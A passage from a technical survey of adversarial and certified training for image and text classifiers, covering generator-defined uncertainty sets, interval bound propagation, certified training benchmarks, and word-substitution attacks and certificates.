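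Wong and Kolter ask for two properties. The "necessary subset" property requires that, for each pair, some member of S(x) lie within a small distance δ of the real changed image. "Sufficient likelihood" requires that real changed images be probable when codes are drawn at random. They prove that a generator with a low enough training loss has both properties, but acknowledge that real generators may not reach the theoretical limit where δ is zero.

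Even a small δ can matter. Write T(x) for the set of all real changed versions of x, and suppose that each of them is within δ of some member of S(x). If the loss rises by at most K per unit of distance, then

$$\max_{x'\in T(x)} L(\theta,x',y) \;\le\; \max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y) + K\delta$$

With δ = 0, this is the inequality for outer relaxations. For a neural network, K can be very large, which is why imperceptible changes fool classifiers. Wong and Kolter report the distance as an average over test pairs, so some real changes may be much farther from the set than that average. Neither property prevents S(x) from containing unrealistic images. A low average error means that typical members look realistic, but an adversary searches for the members that don't.

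In one experiment, the generator learned 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, including blur and fog. The table shows the percentage of test images that each classifier labelled correctly. "New kinds" are three corruptions not used in training. The last two columns show accuracy against a search of the learned set at two radii.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | New kinds | Search, radius 3.9 | Search, radius 10.2 |
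|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| ℓ∞ balls | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Corrupted images directly | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random members of the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst members of the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

The last two columns favour training on the learned set, because the test searches the same set. The new kinds of corruption are a fairer test. On these, worst-case training did better than training on the corrupted images themselves, but training on random members of the set worked almost as well. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety the generator added rather than from the search for the worst case.

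A second experiment trained networks to identify the material at each point of a picture, using a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. On real photographs in varied light, worst-case training over the learned set was less accurate than training directly on such photographs (41.7% against 45.2%). It was more accurate under the worst lighting that the generator could produce at the largest radius (35.4% against 27.1%).

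### What a generator leaves out and makes up

Training can cover a failure only if the generator can produce an image close enough to it. If the generator's code has k numbers, the images it can produce span at most k dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies this as a limit on attacks that search for codes. Its attack adds the difference between two generated images to the original picture. This gives the search up to 2k dimensions and keeps details that the generator can't reproduce.

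A more serious problem for safety is that the generator can miss rare cases, because it usually learns from the same data as the classifier. If waterbirds almost always appear in front of water in those data, the generator will seldom show them on land, where the classifier fails. A larger radius may not help, because no code may produce the missing images.

The radius also leaves out cases that the generator can represent. Wong and Kolter set their largest radius for corruptions, 10.2, to include only 75% of the codes of real corrupted images.

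Generators also invent images. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, measured how often this happens. Their attack doesn't start from an existing picture. It uses a generator G(z, y) that takes a random code z and a label y, such as the digit 7, and searches for a code that minimises

$$-\log f(t\mid G(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\log c(y\mid G(z,y))$$

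The first term rewards images to which the target classifier f assigns the wrong label t. The middle term keeps the code near its random starting point z⁰, so that different starts give different images. The last term rewards images that a helper classifier c still classifies as y.

Five people then labelled each image, and the attack counted as successful only if the majority saw the intended class. One of the MNIST classifiers came with a proof that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. The generated images all fooled it, and people agreed with the intended label for 88.8% of them. Song and colleagues stress that this does not break the proof, which does not cover new images. The attack succeeded 85.2% of the time against an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, compared with 10.4% for the best published pixel attack.

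More than a tenth of the images were therefore invalid. The share varied greatly between classes, and people accepted only 57.3% of the images intended as 1s in the attack on the classifier with the 5.8% guarantee. A developer who trained on all of these images with their intended labels would teach the classifier many wrong answers. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that the helper classifier can't ensure that an image looks realistic, so people need to check the results. Such checking is feasible for a test, but hardly for training, which needs a fresh search in every round.

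People could often tell even the valid generated images from real ones. Shown one of each side by side, they picked out the generated image 76.8% of the time in one comparison, where chance would be 50%. For a pixel attack that succeeded about as often, they did so 92.9% of the time. The generator therefore made the set more realistic than a large norm ball, but not fully realistic.

A changed image can also look realistic but no longer match its label. Stutz and colleagues repeated their experiments with one generator for all classes instead of one per class. They reduced the radius from 0.3 to 0.1, but some images still crossed from one class into another. On-manifold training was then slightly less accurate than ordinary training. Separate generators prevent most of these errors, but they require labelled data and clear classes.

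Developers can avoid a learned generator if they know which changes preserve the label, as with the shifts and rotations that helped on Fashion-MNIST. Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, instead build new points as weighted mixtures of training examples and let the adversary choose the weights. They report better robustness and slightly better accuracy. However, a mixture of two photographs can look like a double exposure, so this set may not be realistic either.

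### Diffusion models

Better generators should reduce these errors, and recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the codes of a pretrained image encoder and decoder of the kind diffusion models use. The decoder tends to produce smooth, coherent changes rather than pixel noise, and the resulting images also fool classifiers the attacker could not access. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes several similar attacks that use diffusion models to make adversarial images look more natural.

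Even with a better generator, the search still needs a limit. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) studies classifiers that use a diffusion model to clean their input. As its adversary took larger steps, the images became highly distorted but still fooled the classifier.

The approach works particularly well when the inputs come from the generator itself. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, trained detectors to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 a fixed prompt, such as "photo of a backpack", and changed only the starting noise until the detector classified the image as a real photograph. They succeeded for all 1,000 prompts they tried, often within about ten steps.

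They then added 6,000 of these images to the training data, labelled as generated. The detectors became significantly better at recognising images from other generators, including newer ones. The usual objections mostly don't apply. Each image is realizable because anyone with the same generator and noise could make it, and its label can't change because everything the generator produces is AI-generated. The set contains no images from other generators, so testing on their images measures robustness outside the set.

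Diffusion models can also help without defining the uncertainty set around each example. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to generate extra training images and also has the classifier learn from their internal representations. Together, these additions improved ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The uncertainty set is still a norm ball around each image, including the generated ones. (Hu and colleagues similarly combine diffusion-generated prompts with a search around each prompt for language models.) The generated images can fill gaps between training examples, and small flaws in them matter less because no adversary is searching for those flaws.

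### Attackers who leave the manifold

Even a perfect generator would not cover an attacker who can submit any image. A person who uploads a file can choose every pixel, and so can add carefully arranged noise that a camera pointed at ordinary scenes rarely produces.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They trained a generator on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes and replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could produce, so every image in the new dataset was exactly on the generator's manifold. They then trained networks against pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels, against changes to the code, or against both by adding the two worst-case losses. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. Fog was not used in training, and the last column shows accuracy on the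 original, unattacked photographs.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack | Fog | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 67.21 |
| Pixel changes | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 | 71.08 |
| On-manifold changes | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 | 73.88 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 | 74.72 |

On-manifold training raised accuracy on unaltered images but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. Training on both on-manifold and pixel attacks kept most of that accuracy gain and nearly all the robustness of pixel training. It also beat pixel training alone on all seven unseen attacks, by 1 to 12 points. Under on-manifold attack, it was 7 points less accurate than on-manifold training alone.

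The last column also shows the generator's error. The ordinary network scored 7.5 points lower on the original photographs than on the generated copies. The networks trained against an adversary lost less, so on this dataset their benefits did not depend on a perfect generator.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why on-manifold training leaves pixel attacks so easy. They studied the region of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary as

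$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along direction j. If the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in all others, d is 20.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. By one estimate, natural images of one class vary in about 10 dimensions, while the region that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class has about 3,060. Another estimate gives about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the network's region. The network therefore confidently assigns the label "cat" to vast numbers of images that look like noise to people.

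A region with that many dimensions comes close to almost every image. In a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 when the region was low-dimensional to about 50 when it filled all the dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust to pixel attacks. This correlation doesn't prove that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than natural images have. On-manifold training gives the classifier no examples from outside the manifold, so its objective doesn't directly train the network to stop classifying images there as cats.

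## Why train against inputs that cannot occur?

An adversarial search can fail to find an error that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each pixel in a picture of an 8 could change by up to 0.1. A gradient search of 200 steps from each of ten starting points failed to fool a small network, but an exhaustive search of the same range of changes found a version that the network labelled as a 2.

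An exhaustive search for the worst input is rarely feasible. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If the input to every ReLU unit had a known sign, the network would be a linear function and its worst point would be easy to find. But each unit whose sign can vary within the set doubles the number of possible cases. Twenty such units give about a million cases, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

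An outer relaxation avoids this problem by using a larger set with a simpler shape. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) considers all the outputs that a network can produce from a norm ball of inputs. These outputs form a region with a complicated shape, so the paper encloses it in a larger convex region with flat sides. A computer can search the larger region completely, but the network must then also be trained against some points that do not correspond to any input in the ball.

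Write x_adv for the worst point that a gradient search finds, and L̄ for the worst loss over the relaxed set. Then

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \bar{L}(\theta, x, y)$$

Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if the bound is small, the true worst case is small too. Adversarial training instead reduces a lower bound, which can be small even when the true worst case is bad. A ball of some chosen radius around a latent state doesn't give an upper bound, because it may leave out states that real inputs produce.

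### Interval bound propagation

The simplest outer relaxation records the lowest and highest value that each unit might take. Gowal and colleagues call the method interval bound propagation.

Suppose input j of a linear layer lies between μ_j − r_j and μ_j + r_j. It then equals μ_j + d_j, where d_j is at most r_j in size. With weights W and constants b, output i of the layer is

$$z_i = \Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\mu_j + b_i\Big) + \sum_j W_{ij} d_j$$

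The last sum is largest when every d_j has its full size r_j and the same sign as its weight, and smallest when all the signs are reversed. The outputs therefore lie in intervals with centres μ′ and radii r′:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU step is easier. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the ends of the old interval give the ends of the new one:

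$$[l,\,u] \;\to\; [\max(0,l),\ \max(0,u)]$$

The computation starts with an interval of radius ε around every pixel and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. It then combines the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the right class still has the highest score, no input within that radius can change the label. Training lowers the loss on these worst-case scores.

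Propagating intervals through the network takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. In a test by Gowal and colleagues on MNIST, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals and 8.5 seconds with a seven-step adversary. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per epoch.

### A safe network that fails the test

Intervals lose track of how units depend on each other. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let the network's output be relu(x) + relu(−x). This is the absolute value of x, so the output really lies in [0, 1]. The interval calculation gives something else:

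1. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1].
2. After the ReLU step, both hidden units lie in [0, 1].
3. Their sum lies in [0, 2].

An output of 2 needs both hidden units to equal 1, which is impossible because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. If any output above 1.5 counts as a failure, the network fails the interval check even though its output never exceeds 1.

Training would then change the network to fix a failure that can't happen. For example, multiplying both hidden units by 0.7 lowers the interval bound to 1.4, which passes the test. It also lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.7. If 1 was the right answer there, the change has made the network less accurate without preventing any real failure.

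The relaxation that Wong and Kolter use keeps some of the connection between units. If the input v of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, the last condition limits relu(x) to at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) to at most (1 − x)/2. The two limits add up to 1, which is the true maximum. The relaxed set still contains impossible hidden states, such as both units at 0.5 when x = 0, but they don't loosen the bound because none of them gives an output above 1.

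Splitting the problem into cases also works. The first hidden unit is 0 when x is negative and the second is 0 when x is positive, so intervals give exactly [0, 1] in each case. The best verifiers, the programs that check finished networks, combine relaxation with case splitting and split only where the relaxation is too loose to give an answer.

In deep networks, the intervals can become very loose. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear layers widened them by a factor of 10 to 100. But training can make a network's intervals almost exact. Gowal and colleagues used interval training on MNIST with a radius of 0.3, and could then prove an error rate of at most 8.21% with intervals alone, or 8.05% with a much slower exact solver. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2 brightness levels, the bounds were further apart, at 55.88% and 49.98%.

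### More attacks, shorter proofs

Paul Christiano describes this trade as a primal problem and its dual. In the primal problem, the adversary looks for an input on which the system fails, while the dual is the search for a certificate that no such input exists. The most direct certificate is a list of every input, each one checked. Even for black-and-white 28-by-28-pixel images, this list would have 2⁷⁸⁴ entries.

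A proof system can shorten the certificate by allowing the adversary more kinds of attack. With intervals, the adversary may choose any value in each unit's range, regardless of the other units' values. It then only has to pick the worse end of each interval, and the certificate shrinks to two numbers per unit. In the example, however, this lets the adversary win with a hidden state that no allowed input can produce.

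Wong and Kolter's relaxation has a different short certificate, a list of multipliers. In the example, multiplying both upper limits by 1 and adding them cancels x and gives a bound of 1. Other valid multipliers may give a looser bound, but it is still true, so the best ones aren't required. Wong and Kolter compute good multipliers with one backward pass through a slightly modified network.

Christiano also mentions proofs that rely on the fact that sums of squares can never be negative. The adversary can respond to such a proof with a pseudodistribution, a list of claimed averages that passes every test the proof system can apply. These averages need not come from a real input or a real probability distribution over inputs.

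To see how an impossible list can pass, suppose three people each wear a red or a blue hat. At least two hats must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ, and on average a pair differs at most two thirds of the time. If the adversary claims that each hat is red half the time and that every pair differs 75% of the time, no distribution of hats fits the claim.

Write a, b and c for the hats, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. The claimed average of each product ab, bc and ca is −0.5, so the claimed average of (a + b + c)² is 3 + 2 × (−1.5) = 0. A square can average 0, so this test doesn't expose the claim, and neither does the square of any other weighted sum of the hats. A more complicated square does:

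$$(1+ab+bc+ca)^2 = 4\,(1+ab+bc+ca)$$

This equation holds for every choice of hats, but the adversary's numbers give the right-hand side an average of −2. Allowing more complicated squares therefore rules out more impossible attacks, but makes the certificate longer and harder to find. Pseudo-inputs involve the same tradeoff for descriptions of situations.

### The paradox of certified training

A tighter relaxation contains fewer impossible states. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) proves that if training always found the best parameters, a strictly tighter relaxation would produce a network at least as good as a looser one would. This is because the tighter relaxation certifies every example that the looser one does on any given network, including the looser one's best network.

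In practice, the opposite usually happens. The table shows some of their results. The tightness score measures how many images each relaxation certifies on the same ordinary MNIST network over a range of radii. The last two columns give the percentage of test images certified after training with each relaxation, at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity to weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
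|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN with intervals in hidden layers | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2 | Out of memory |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Intervals are by far the loosest method, yet they gave the best result in both columns. In one of the other comparisons, on clothing images, CROWN with intervals in the hidden layers did slightly better.

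Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by the shape of the loss, which jumps under some relaxations. CROWN, for instance, chooses between two lower limits for each uncertain ReLU unit, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the choice. For the output relu(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and an adjustable weight w, CROWN's lower bound is 1 when w is just below 0 and about 0 when w is just above it, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. The gradient does not indicate that the jump is near.

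The other problem is how sensitive the bounds are to changes in the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move in a given direction. DeepZ and CROWN bounds can instead be ratios of very high-degree polynomials, which create many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

This explanation fits the results, and the pattern held with other starting weights, learning rates and optimisers. But this doesn't show how much each property matters. When the researchers modified a relaxation to repair one property, they often damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this explanation and proposes smoothing the loss. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) still found in *CTBENCH* that intervals were the most effective relaxation for training.

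### Relaxing only part of the set

Müller and colleagues kept the intervals but applied them to a small part of the ball. Their method, SABR, works as follows:

1. Run a gradient search over the full ball to find a point with a high loss.
2. Place a much smaller box around that point, moving it if necessary so that it stays inside the ball.
3. Propagate intervals from the small box and train on the resulting worst-case scores.

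For one CIFAR-10 network, the small box had 5% of the full radius. At 100%, the method would be ordinary interval training, and at 0% it would be adversarial training. Shrinking the box reduces the error more than proportionally, because the intervals grow faster than the radius.

When training covers only part of the ball, the training loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the full ball, so a low value guarantees nothing about the rest. A slower verifier provides the guarantee after training by checking the full ball with a tighter relaxation and case splitting. The set used in training can therefore leave out most of the ball without weakening the final proof, as long as training produces a network that the verifier can certify.

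That limits how small the box can be. As Müller and colleagues shrank it, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose, but the share of images the verifier could certify rose at first and then fell. Their measurements of ReLU units help explain the fall. After plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, interval bounds left the sign of 65.5% of the units undecided, which leaves far too many cases for a verifier to check. The figure was 3.67% after SABR and 1.18% after interval training.

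MTL-IBP, another recent method, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss, which may underestimate the worst-case loss, and the interval loss, which usually overestimates it.

### What current methods can certify

Mao and colleagues retrained networks with the main methods under equal conditions, using the same seven-layer design. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. "Attacked" means the network withstood a strong attack, and "certified" means a verifier proved the label correct throughout the ball. Ordinary training reached 91.27% accuracy on unaltered images.

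| Training | Unaltered, 2 levels | Attacked, 2 levels | Certified, 2 levels | Unaltered, 8 levels | Attacked, 8 levels | Certified, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.67 | 72.41 | About 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | About 0 |
| Intervals | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

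The zeros for adversarial training are estimates. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and certified none of them.

At a radius of 2 levels, interval training produced a less accurate network than adversarial training did. Fewer images also survived attack, though almost all of those that did were proven robust. SABR and MTL-IBP recovered much of this loss. At 8 levels, the methods scored similarly under attack, although a stronger form of adversarial training in the same study reached 42.48%. The catalogue record at this radius, 75.28%, came from a far larger network and is a score under attack without a proof of robustness.

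Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the same methods more thoroughly. At 2 levels, SABR classified 81.96% of unaltered images correctly and certified 64.11%. At 8 levels, better tuning mostly improved ordinary accuracy, and plain intervals certified 35.35%, as many as the newer methods. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also found that choosing settings on the test images, as is usual, inflates the results, and they did this for their own main figures.

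*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports the newest networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. One certifies 66.04% of CIFAR-10 images at 2 levels, with 83.54% accuracy on unaltered images. At 8 levels, the best figure is 35.49%, compared with 32.04% for Gowal and colleagues eight years earlier. SortNet, which instead uses a network design that limits how fast the outputs can change, reached 40.39% at 8 levels in a comparison by Müller and colleagues, though it did worse than SABR at 2 levels.

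Verification has become a bottleneck too. For a wider version of the network at 2 levels, 14.33% of the checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds. Some of the images in those checks may be safe, but they don't count as certified.

Certificates can cover more than pixel changes. Researchers have used intervals to certify text classifiers against word substitutions. One of the competition's tasks connects a generator of slanted MNIST digits to a classifier, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier is right on every digit the generator can make from a ball of codes. Another covers camera movement in a room, but only over about a hundredth of a millimetre.

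## Which changes to a text belong in the set?

Text has no equivalent of a barely visible change to an image. One replaced word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers have used three kinds of uncertainty set for a text x with L words:

$$U_{\text{sub}}(x)=\{x' : x'_i\in S_i(x)\ \text{for}\ i=1,\dots,L\}$$

$$U_{\text{edit}}(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le k\}$$

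$$U_{\text{para}}(x)=\{x' : x'\ \text{has the same meaning as}\ x\}$$

In the substitution set, S_i(x) lists the words allowed at position i, including the original word, and all positions can change at once. In the edit set, d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character or token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn x into x′. The definition of the paraphrase set gives no procedure for deciding which texts belong to it.

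Substitution and edit sets are finite but very large. Ten words with four options each give 4¹⁰, or about a million sentences. The IMDB film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had a median of 10³¹ variants each. Edit sets start smaller but grow quickly as more edits are allowed. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) counts up to 85,686 versions of a news item within one character edit, so two edits can give billions.

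The sets defined by character edits, synonym swaps and paraphrases overlap only partly. Changing one character turns "It is now safe to enter" into "It is not safe to enter", which is in the edit set but not in the paraphrase set. "You can go in without danger" is a fair paraphrase of the first sentence, but it is many edits away and swapping individual words for synonyms does not produce it.

### Where synonym lists come from

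Later work on word substitution mostly builds its lists in the way that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their attack alters a review until a classifier mistakes praise for criticism or the reverse. It replaces a word as follows:

1. Find the eight nearest words in a space of word vectors, and discard any that are too far away.
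2. Try each remaining word in the sentence and use a language model to score how well it fits the words around it. Keep the best four.
3. Choose the word that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong answer.

A genetic search then combines and further alters a population of 60 such texts for up to 20 rounds.

Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so opposites such as "good" and "bad", which occur in similar contexts, have similar vectors. Alzantot and colleagues therefore used counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This helps, but near-synonyms still form chains. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by such chains as one word, which would make any model robust to the swaps. But 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad",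 "excellent" and "terrible".

An attack that replaces the same word repeatedly can drift away from the original meaning through a chain of near-synonyms. Jia and colleagues therefore based each word's list of allowed substitutes on the original text and permitted only one swap per position. A list can still contain a bad synonym, and swaps that are acceptable individually can produce a broken sentence when combined.

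### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Alzantot and colleagues changed the classifier's answer on 97% of reviews by replacing 14.7% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers read altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", reviews altered by the genetic attack scored 2.70. Those altered by TextFooler, a faster attack that replaces the most important words first, scored 3.28. In one case, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike". According to a grammar checker, 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's had more errors than the originals.

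Morris and colleagues then restricted TextFooler to swaps between words much closer in meaning, required the whole text to stay close to the original by an automatic measure, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. They chose the limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table shows the results for three collections of reviews.

| Reviews | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
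|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

At least on the Movie Review data, a weak search doesn't explain the drop, because the genetic search succeeded only 12.0% of the time under the same strict limits. Some real failures remained, such as when changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned a negative verdict into a positive one. The strict limits probably exclude some acceptable rewordings, so the lower success rates don't measure robustness to all changes that preserve meaning.

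The volunteers' 92.3% and the low meaning scores are compatible, because a review's meaning can change while its sentiment stays negative. For training a sentiment classifier, an altered review belongs in the set if its sentiment is the same. For other tasks, even preserving the meaning isn't always enough. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. So whether a change belongs in the set depends on the task as well as on the words. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) tested a range of attacks and found that most of them often produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve even the label.

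Invalid examples can also harm training. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a model's training data, its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. Adding 825 examples from the strict version raised it slightly. Neither addition made the model noticeably more robust, and Alzantot and colleagues gained no robustness from adding 1,000 of their own examples. But both groups added a fixed batch of texts, while worst-case training searches for new failures as the model changes.

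### Certifying every combination of swaps

Jia and colleagues avoided the search by relaxing the set. At each position in the text, they drew the smallest box around the vectors of all the allowed words. They then carried interval bounds through the network and trained it to reduce the highest loss those bounds allowed. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews.

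On IMDB, an ordinary network classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 7.9% under the genetic attack. Training on four random variants of each review raised accuracy under the attack to 35.2%. Certified training raised it to 75.0%, and the bounds proved that 74.2% of reviews would be classified correctly under every allowed combination of swaps. Certified training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%.

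No combination of listed swaps can change the model's correct verdict on a certified review. The certificate doesn't cover unlisted synonyms or inserted words. It also doesn't test whether the listed swaps preserve a review's sentiment. If one of them reverses it, the certificate proves that the model will give the altered review the wrong label.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed at most δ swaps. They took the change that each single swap makes to the text's vectors, multiplied it by δ, and added it to the original to get a stretched point. The convex hull of the original and these stretched points, meaning all their weighted averages, contains every text with up to δ swaps. With δ = 2, for example, a text with two swaps lies halfway between the stretched points for those swaps. A box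 at every position would ignore the limit, because it contains texts in which everything has changed.

Their sets were small enough to check every variant of short sentences from film reviews. The attack in the table uses gradients to choose up to three replacements. Each typo replaces a character with one next to it on the keyboard. All figures are percentages of sentences classified correctly.

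| Training | Typos: unaltered | Typos: attack | Typos: every variant | Synonyms: unaltered | Synonyms: attack | Synonyms: every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Random variants | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

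Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model's accuracy against typos was 74.9% when measured with an attack, but 25.8% when they checked every variant. The attack had missed changes as simple as "seen" to "sern". With synonyms, the gap between the two measurements was only about two points. A sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants but up to 1,436,026 typo variants, so there were far more typo variants in which the attack could miss a failure. The networks were shallow, and the researchers expect the interval bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

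### Balls, boxes and hulls

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared shapes for the set around each word. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and its two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The convex hull of the three points is a triangle with an area of 0.5. The smallest box containing them is a square with an area of 1, which includes the corner (1, 1), where there is no word. A ball around the original word needs a radius of 1 to reach the synonyms, so its area is about 3.14.

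Dong and colleagues trained against the convex hull of the allowed words' vectors. Their adversary gives each word a weight and follows the gradient to the worst weighted average. Most such averages don't correspond to any word, so a penalty pushes nearly all the weight onto one word. On IMDB, this penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under the PWWS attack and from 80.6% to 82.2% on unaltered reviews. A stronger penalty made the network less accurate on unaltered reviews and under the genetic attack, because the adversary no longer found hard enough cases.

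An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, had 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack after training with hulls, 64.7% with boxes and 20.1% with balls. Some of the difference between hulls and boxes may come from the training method, since box training minimises an interval bound and hull training uses a search. Box training also gives a certificate, whereas the hull result shows only that the network withstood particular attacks.

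### Voting over random replacements

Interval bounds are hard to apply to large pretrained models. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's predictions. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with one drawn at random from a set of related words, classifies every copy, and outputs the most common prediction.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between these replacement sets. Let q_i be the smallest share of its replacements that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. Swapping words for synonyms can then change any answer's share of the vote by at most

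$$1-\prod_i q_i$$

where the product runs over the words an attacker may swap. The leading answer could lose this much and the runner-up could gain as much, so the certificate requires a lead of more than twice this amount. If an attacker can swap two words with 95% overlap, the vote shares can change by at most 9.75 points and the lead must exceed 19.5 points. With 20 such words, the lead would have to exceed 128 points, which is impossible.

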